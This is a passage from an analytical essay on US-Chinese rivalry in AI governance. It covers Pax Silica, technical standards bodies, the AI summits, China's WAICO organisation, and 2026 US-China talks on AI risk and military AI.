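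The Chinese account also assumes that Western rules serve American power, a view the current US government does not share. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government said that the work of bodies including the OECD and the G7 had too often led to burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. The Trump administration opposes working with international governing bodies on frameworks for AI, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). In New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, an American official promises to resist "the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations". This objection resembles China's complaint about long-arm jurisdiction.

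The United States still influences AI rules, but now more through companies. At the White House on 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Washington Model, a set of voluntary rules for developing AI safely. Allen Alekeyev describes the consequences for a smaller country in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026). Kazakhstan's law requires the owners of AI systems to label synthetic content, but most of the widely used systems belong to these companies, so its government has to negotiate with them. Alekeyev borrows the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the capacity to set the framework within which others choose. This idea describes Kazakhstan's position better than "hegemony" does, and it also applies to China, since Kazakhstan built its national language model with the Chinese company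 01.AI.

### Pax Silica and the letter

Pax Silica fits the charge better than the OECD or the G7 does. The United States and eight other countries launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to finished models. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* prints the declaration in full. The signatories never mention China, but they almost certainly mean it when they complain of "state-backed overcapacity" and say they want to coordinate in protecting sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern".

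By the summer of 2026, Pax Silica had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, so it is not a very small circle. Nor is it simply Western, since India and Kazakhstan belong to it. In the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), EU officials say they signed to secure supply chains and create openings for European business. France had at first opposed joining, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China*. A government that debates whether to join and then joins for its own reasons is not acting as a vassal.

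Bean lists the usual criticisms of Pax Silica, including that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Science and Technology Daily also quotes a Spanish institute's remark that the initiative lacked an "implementation mechanism". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, which warns that the initiative could break up global supply chains. Pax Silica could eventually prove both weak and disruptive, but there is currently better evidence that it is weak.

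In June 2026, alongside the second Pax Silica summit, 35 governments and other economies signed what Reuters calls the AI Opportunity Statement and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The text is mild and does not require signatories to stay out of other groups. They favour regulation that encourages innovation and support both open and closed models. They also plan joint work on energy, minerals and chips, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack".

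The US State Department then drafted a letter that would have added such a condition. Reuters saw the undated draft and reported on it in mid-August, in a story that AsiaOne published as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). In the letter, addressed to all 35 signatories, the department described Pax Silica as a commitment that they could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter did not name China, but a US official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". The other initiative was plainly WAICO, the organisation that China had launched in July. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both.

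The State Department apparently never sent the letter. Alekeyev wrote on 9 November 2026 that it remained unsent and that its wording could still change. Reuters could not establish in August when officials meant to send it. Chinese commentary has been less careful. In the Global Times article *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, Qi and Yin (2026) wrote that the United States was "reportedly pressuring dozens of countries", but Reuters had found only a plan to press them. A leak can still frighten governments, and this one may have had some of the letter's intended effect.

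China replied officially on 19 August. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), Lin said that all countries may decide for themselves whom to work with, and that China "firmly opposes forcing countries to take sides". Lin also asked for respect for every country's digital sovereignty. The reply is effective because China asks the 35 governments only to keep their options open, which most of them want to do anyway.

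Some American and independent commentators agree with part of the Chinese critique. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but doubts that it should be tied to a choice between the United States and China, since many governments already worry about depending on the United States. The Brookings article credits the group with useful protection against Chinese pressure but notes that American interests shape it.

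In November ten of Pax Silica's some two dozen members went further and signed a San Francisco Declaration on guarding sensitive AI technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the result "an exclusive small circle", and the signatories were indeed a smaller group than the full membership. Combs's report appeared on 16 November, the day the US government issued its rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, so signing the declaration did not exempt Singapore from American controls. That supports the Chinese claim that Washington places itself above its partners, but it also makes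 Pax Silica look less like a bloc, since blocs usually reward their members' loyalty.

### Who writes the technical standards?

Technical standards get less attention than declarations but may matter more in the long run. A standard is an agreed specification, such as how a company should manage the risks of its AI systems or how to describe the quality of training data. Three international bodies produce many of them. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies, one for each country. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are governments, though companies can join its work and submit proposals.

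ISO and IEC develop AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42, which they set up in 2017. Each country has one vote, so China and the United States have the same voting weight as Luxembourg. A member proposes a new standard, and work begins if two-thirds of the voting members agree and enough of them promise to send experts. These experts form a working group and write a draft, and the national bodies send comments until the text is settled. In the main vote, the draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

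Standards committees make most of their decisions before they vote. Whoever writes the first draft sets the terms for everyone else, and keeping up with the revisions takes staff, money and years of meetings. The convenor of a working group judges when the experts have reached consensus, and the secretariat organises the committee's business. Rich countries and large companies can afford to take part in all this, but a small country's standards body may have nobody to send.

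International standards are voluntary, but trade rules and contracts can give them force. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, and public buyers write standards into contracts. If a standard requires a patented method, the patent's owner can collect royalties from everyone who follows it, and a company whose product already fits the standard doesn't need to redesign it. Standards can also include political choices. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies including ZTE and Dahua were proposing facial-recognition standards at the ITU, whose standards many developing countries adopt as policy. Critics feared that the specifications would make surveillance systems normal in places with few privacy laws.

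Chinese complaints about standards begin with the advantage of incumbents, which Cai Cuihong's "rules and standards" pillar describes. Latecomers must build on specifications that suit the patents and products of those who came first. A dispute over wireless security made the complaint concrete. In 2003 China ordered companies to use its own system, WAPI, in wireless devices sold in the country. American officials called the order a trade barrier, partly because foreign companies would have had to work with Chinese firms that held the secret encryption method. China suspended the order in 2004. Two years later, national standards bodies rejected WAPI as an international standard and approved a rival from the US-based Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. China's standards agency accused the institute of unethical lobbying and appealed without success.

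A more recent complaint is about outright exclusion. After the US government blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, temporarily restricted the company's participation. The blacklisting also hurt American companies, because their engineers weren't sure what they could legally discuss in meetings that Huawei attended. Some kept quiet while Huawei's engineers continued to take part. In June 2020, the Commerce Department changed its rules to let American companies take part in such meetings again.

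The record of who holds the posts does not support a claim that China is shut out:

| Post | Holder |
|---|---|
| President of ISO, 2015–2017 | Zhang Xiaogang, China |
| Secretary-General of the ITU, 2015–2022 | Zhao Houlin, China |
| President of the IEC, 2020–2022 | Shu Yinbiao, China |
| Secretary-General of the ITU from January 2023 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin, United States |
| Secretariat of SC 42 | American National Standards Institute |
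| First chair of SC 42 | Wael William Diab, then at Huawei |

Within SC 42, China led one of the five early working groups, on computational methods, and the United States led another, on data. The committee held its first full meeting in Beijing in April 2018. The United States has the more useful position because the secretariat's work is permanent, while a presidency is partly ceremonial. Across ISO as a whole, Germany and the United States have long run many more committees than China, though China has been catching up since the early 2000s. Posts are a rough measure of influence. Diab, for example, became chair of an American-run committee while working for a Chinese company, so his post is hard to credit to either country.

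The complaint about inherited advantage is reasonably well founded, but the complaint about exclusion is valid only for some industry groups at some times. China has responded to the inherited advantage by sending more experts and proposing more standards, which suggests that it considers the system biased but still worth taking part in.

### Free association and the AI summits

Defenders of the smaller groups reply that like-minded states may cooperate as they choose. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), describes Pax Silica as cooperation among "like-minded countries" to strengthen supply chains. Lin Jian's own principle that every country may decide whom to work with supports this reply, because it allows Japan to work with the United States and without China. China has also founded selective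 groups, including the Shanghai Cooperation Organization.

The argument that countries are free to form their own groups works for the OECD and the G7, which wrote principles for themselves and let others adopt them. It works less well for Pax Silica, because part of the group's purpose is to coordinate efforts to deny technology to an outsider. According to Reuters, Washington wants its partners to make a choice so that it can "starve China of resources" in the AI race. If that is accurate, the aim comes close to what China's 2023 initiative condemns. An American official could answer that obstructing a military rival is legitimate. That is a respectable position, but it relies on security rather than free association.

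The letter is harder still to defend as free association, because it tells the group's members who else they may associate with. A club may set conditions for membership, and the only penalty in the draft was exclusion from the club. But the United States also controls the chips that members need. Al Manassa points out that countries relying on American-linked technology may face US export controls, so a government weighing the letter would have had to consider that risk as well as losing its seat at a summit.

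Western governments can also point out that they did not exclude China from the main AI summits. China attended the first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and signed its declaration on the risks of advanced AI together with the United States. Its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, repeated the initiative's line about equal rights for countries of every size. China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the statement. It signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused to. Kratsios (2026) recalled a year later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

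China and the United States both signed the non-binding declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, along with Russia, Iran and the European Union, according to MeriTalk. At the same summit, the American delegation rejected global governance in favour of what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) called "real AI sovereignty". By then both governments were promising other countries sovereignty, and the United States proposed to provide it by selling them American technology.

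The summits are good evidence against the claim that the West shut China out of AI governance altogether. They answer the narrower complaint less well, because China's access shrank as the work became more practical. On the second day at Bletchley, Britain gathered a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, to agree on testing new models. In November 2024 the United States convened a network of government AI safety institutes with nine other members, again without China. China had no designated counterpart to send at the time, and the members had reasons not to share methods for probing dangerous capabilities with a military rival. Still, China was left out of the meetings where officials compared actual tests, even though it had signed the Bletchley declaration.

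## How China uses the critique in AI diplomacy

Since 2024, Chinese diplomats have paired their complaint about American power with an offer to share AI, because the complaint alone gives other governments no practical reason to side with China. They say that a few rich countries may want to keep AI to themselves, but China will share it. They first put this offer into a UN General Assembly resolution, and two years later it became the basis for an organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

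### From a resolution to an action plan

On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI. More than 140 countries sponsored it, and it passed by consensus. The resolution is non-binding and leaves out military AI. It calls for more help for developing countries and a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI.

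The United States supported China's resolution. In March China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and a US spokesperson said American diplomats had worked on the Chinese text to bring it into line with their own. Agreement was easy partly because the Chinese resolution blamed nobody for the gap between rich and poor countries. But China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters the same day that proposed US limits on investment in Chinese AI would divide the world over standards and rules. The consensus is good evidence that governments wanted help for poorer countries, but it can't be evidence that they accepted the charge of US hegemony, because the United States was part of it.

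That December, China and Zambia launched a "Group of Friends" at the United Nations to follow up on the resolution. Zambia was a good choice of partner because it belonged to none of the seven governance initiatives that the UN's advisory body had examined.

Premier Li Qiang made the complaint more openly on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and named a shortage of chips as one obstacle to its development. In the same speech Li proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presents as part of an effort to make AI development "open, inclusive and equitable".

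The Chinese government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that day, three days after the Trump administration announced its plan to export the American AI stack. The Chinese plan has 13 points and is more practical than the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. It calls for data centres and clean power, open-source communities, shared work on safety testing, and training for developing countries. It relies on existing bodies (ISO, the IEC and the ITU) for technical standards. However, it is mostly a list of aims and gave governments no way to apply for a data centre.

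### What WAICO is

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was supposed to supply the missing institution. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

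SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, summarises the agreement in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Under the agreement, a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state can join WAICO, and the Council may admit observers and set up working groups. WAICO's priorities are to build capacity through training, joint research and exchanges between policymakers, to match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and to support the United Nations' work on AI.

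Setting standards is not one of the three. The working groups could still take it up, and Xi Jinping called for closer coordination on "governance rules and technical standards" the day after the signing. SESEC asks how the organisation will balance capacity-building against standards when most of its members have limited technology of their own.

Voting and funding will probably determine how independent WAICO is, and SESEC describes WAICO's leadership and governance as unfinished. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched a decade earlier, China holds about 26 percent of the votes and can block the most important decisions alone, because they need 75 percent. If every member of WAICO's Council has an equal vote, smaller countries could outvote China. Even then, a Secretariat based in Shanghai and funded mainly by China would find it hard to go against Chinese wishes.

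SESEC's list of members, which counts Russia as an Asian country, had reached 37 by the time it was published:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
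| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Five of the later members, Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam, signed together on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave the latest count as 38 and called them all founding members, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report.

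China's legislature had ratified the agreement three days earlier (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Guo said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organisation was still in preparation. Nearly four months after the ceremony, WAICO had a headquarters city and many signatories but was not yet operating.

### What Xi criticised and what he promised

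Xi announced WAICO's creation on 17 July 2026, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). His criticism of the United States was indirect. He asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He also wanted to prevent a "new historical injustice", a phrase likely to remind many listeners of what happened to countries that industrialised late.

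Xi's remark about national security came directly after a call to keep AI "always under human control". Pairing the two allowed him to present China as serious about the dangers of AI while rejecting the main reason American officials give for their export controls. He did not explain how to tell a genuine security measure from an overstretched one.

He promised that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years. It would also develop centres for applying AI with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

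The 5,000 training places over five years come to only seven or eight per country per year, because the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, has more than 130 members. Some of those places will be seats at seminars. Even seven trained officials would be useful to a government whose standards body has nobody to send to meetings, but they won't build an AI industry. MAZU, a warning system, may do more good because it can help people who have never heard of it.

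None of these promises includes chips, although Li Qiang had named them as a bottleneck a year before. China can hardly give away the best chips when its own developers are short of them. Instead, it is offering engineers, applications and software, which it has plenty of.

### Who joined and who stayed out

WAICO's first 37 members have roughly 40 percent of the world's people on current population figures, though SESEC cites a Chinese estimate of nearly half. China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' combined population. The membership is still broad for an organisation a few months old, and it includes several of the largest developing countries.

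None of the 37 signatories belongs to the OECD or the European Union. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank attracted more rich countries. Britain, Germany, France, Australia and South Korae all became founding members, although the US government had discouraged its allies from joining. The bank had capital to lend and contracts to award, whereas WAICO has little to offer a rich country beyond closer relations with China. Some countries in the Global South also did not sign, including India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which belong with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies. India and the Emirates do belong to Pax Silica. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the July conference, so many governments presumably attended without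 signing.

Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica. Its minister for AI signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev attended the conference the next day. The American letter telling partners to choose between the two groups was still a draft, so Kazakhstan had not had to give up either membership. Belonging to both is an obvious policy for a country that lies between Russia and China and also wants American technology, and it does not require Kazakhstan to take a position on US hegemony.

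The US chip rule of November 2026 singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil, Singapore and Thailand for licences. The first three are founders of WAICO. The stated reason, the risk that chips will be diverted to Chinese users, fits this list better than punishment for joining WAICO, which is unlikely because Singapore and Thailand are not among its 37 members and Singapore belongs to Pax Silica. But the rule gives Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil a reason of their own to agree with China about long-arm jurisdiction, one they did not have when they signed in July.

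It is hard to tell from a signature whether a government accepts the Chinese critique. Russia, Iran and Cuba are under heavy US sanctions and were denouncing American power long before AI became an issue. Malaysia, by contrast, began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, which helped the United States enforce its controls, and joined WAICO a year later. A government convinced that the controls were hegemonic would probably not have helped enforce them. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs to the signing, which suggests that it saw WAICO at least partly as an economic opportunity.

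Cheap Chinese models are a poor explanation for joining, however, because anyone can download an open-weight model without being a member. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a model for South-East Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen, and American startups use Chinese models as well. The popularity of these models is evidence that they are cheap, good and adaptable, but it is very little evidence of what their users think of American power. Membership adds access to training, introductions to suppliers, some goodwill in Beijing and a seat in the organisation before its rules are settled. Those benefits are sufficient reasons to sign, particularly when signing requires so little.

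### A fairer forum or a Chinese one?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave WAICO its most valuable endorsement. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. Tokayev thought WAICO could become a leading international institution. As a Chinese state news agency, Xinhua had a strong incentive to choose the most favorable remarks, but Guterres's point is sound, and his advisory body had made much the same point with figures in 2024.

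His argument supports the United Nations even more strongly, because every country already has a seat there. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that is open to all its members. WAICO might add practical help, if it has the staff and money to provide it. For a ministry in Togo or Laos, that help could be more useful than another forum to speak in.

American officials objected to China's governance diplomacy before WAICO existed. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it listed countering Chinese influence in international bodies as an aim. Two months later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised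 control over AI. Kratsios's objection would apply to WAICO even if it were perfectly fair, and it leaves China without an American rival in offering a forum to governments that want one.

The worry about Chinese influence is plausible because WAICO could spread Chinese standards without coercion. Suppose it matches a transport ministry with a supplier of traffic-management systems. The supplier will often be Chinese, since China has by far the largest AI industry of any member. The system comes with Chinese specifications, engineers who trained in China maintain it, and the next ministry buys something compatible. Cai Cuihong describes American platforms and rules reinforcing each other in a similar way. WAICO members could also vote together in ISO.

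Open-weight models weaken this mechanism somewhat, because a country can run them on its own machines and change them. It still depends on whoever supplies the machines and the next version. Foreign users also inherit some of the developer's choices. A US government evaluation in September 2025 found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The US government has an interest in that result, but its direction is unsurprising because Chinese law requires public AI services to follow the Communist Party's line on political subjects.

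SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether WAICO will produce "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". That caution seems right for now, because the organisation has barely begun. Better evidence will come from the Council's voting rules, who pays for and runs the Secretariat, and whether the matching platform recommends Indian or French suppliers over Chinese ones.

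### Talks with the United States on AI risk

While Chinese diplomats were taking the critique to the Global South, their government was arranging talks on AI risk with the United States. Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits that summit with making the two governments' approach to AI more pragmatic. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI under the Trump administration.

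On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that Beijing and Washington had held their "first dialogue on AI" during the eighth round of their trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators believed Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after the partnerships China had formed in Shanghai. American officials may simply have thought that frontier models had become dangerous enough to discuss.

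During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents to each other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would be in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one calls the talks an "AI Dialogue" and the American one a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

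ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to go further at the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, by comparing methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The governments do not appear to have announced a separate November round of the dialogue. The evidence of progress comes from the Trump-Xi meeting on 19 November, and accounts of it differ.

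Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent announced something firmer the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. A ship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile before anyone can approve it, which the second commitment probably allows but the first does not.

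The Chinese account mentions no military agreement. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reproduces Xinhua's report, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This call for cooperation is compatible with what Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. The 2024 nuclear understanding covered much less, but both governments put it in writing.

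The meeting came three days after the new US chip rule and two days after China had called that rule economic coercion. Neither government required the other to back down before talking. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and much mutual praise, with the chip dispute unresolved. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American labs needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump spoke against global regulation of AI at the same APEC summit, while Xi asked for coordination on safety.

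China has been able to criticise the United States and cooperate with it partly because the cooperation still requires little sacrifice from either country. An incident channel doesn't require either to give up chips or customers, and both would lose from a misunderstanding about an AI system that had gone wrong. Inspecting each other's data centres or limiting training would be much harder, because each country would have to trust the other's motives while accusing it of hiding them.

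The talks are also hard to reconcile with what China tells its partners in WAICO. If AI is too important for a handful of countries to govern, two countries should not be setting its military limits on their own. Chinese officials could answer that the states with the most dangerous systems have to speak to each other first, and that a hotline works best between two parties. That answer is reasonable, and the G7 governments could have defended the code of conduct they wrote for their own companies in much the same way.
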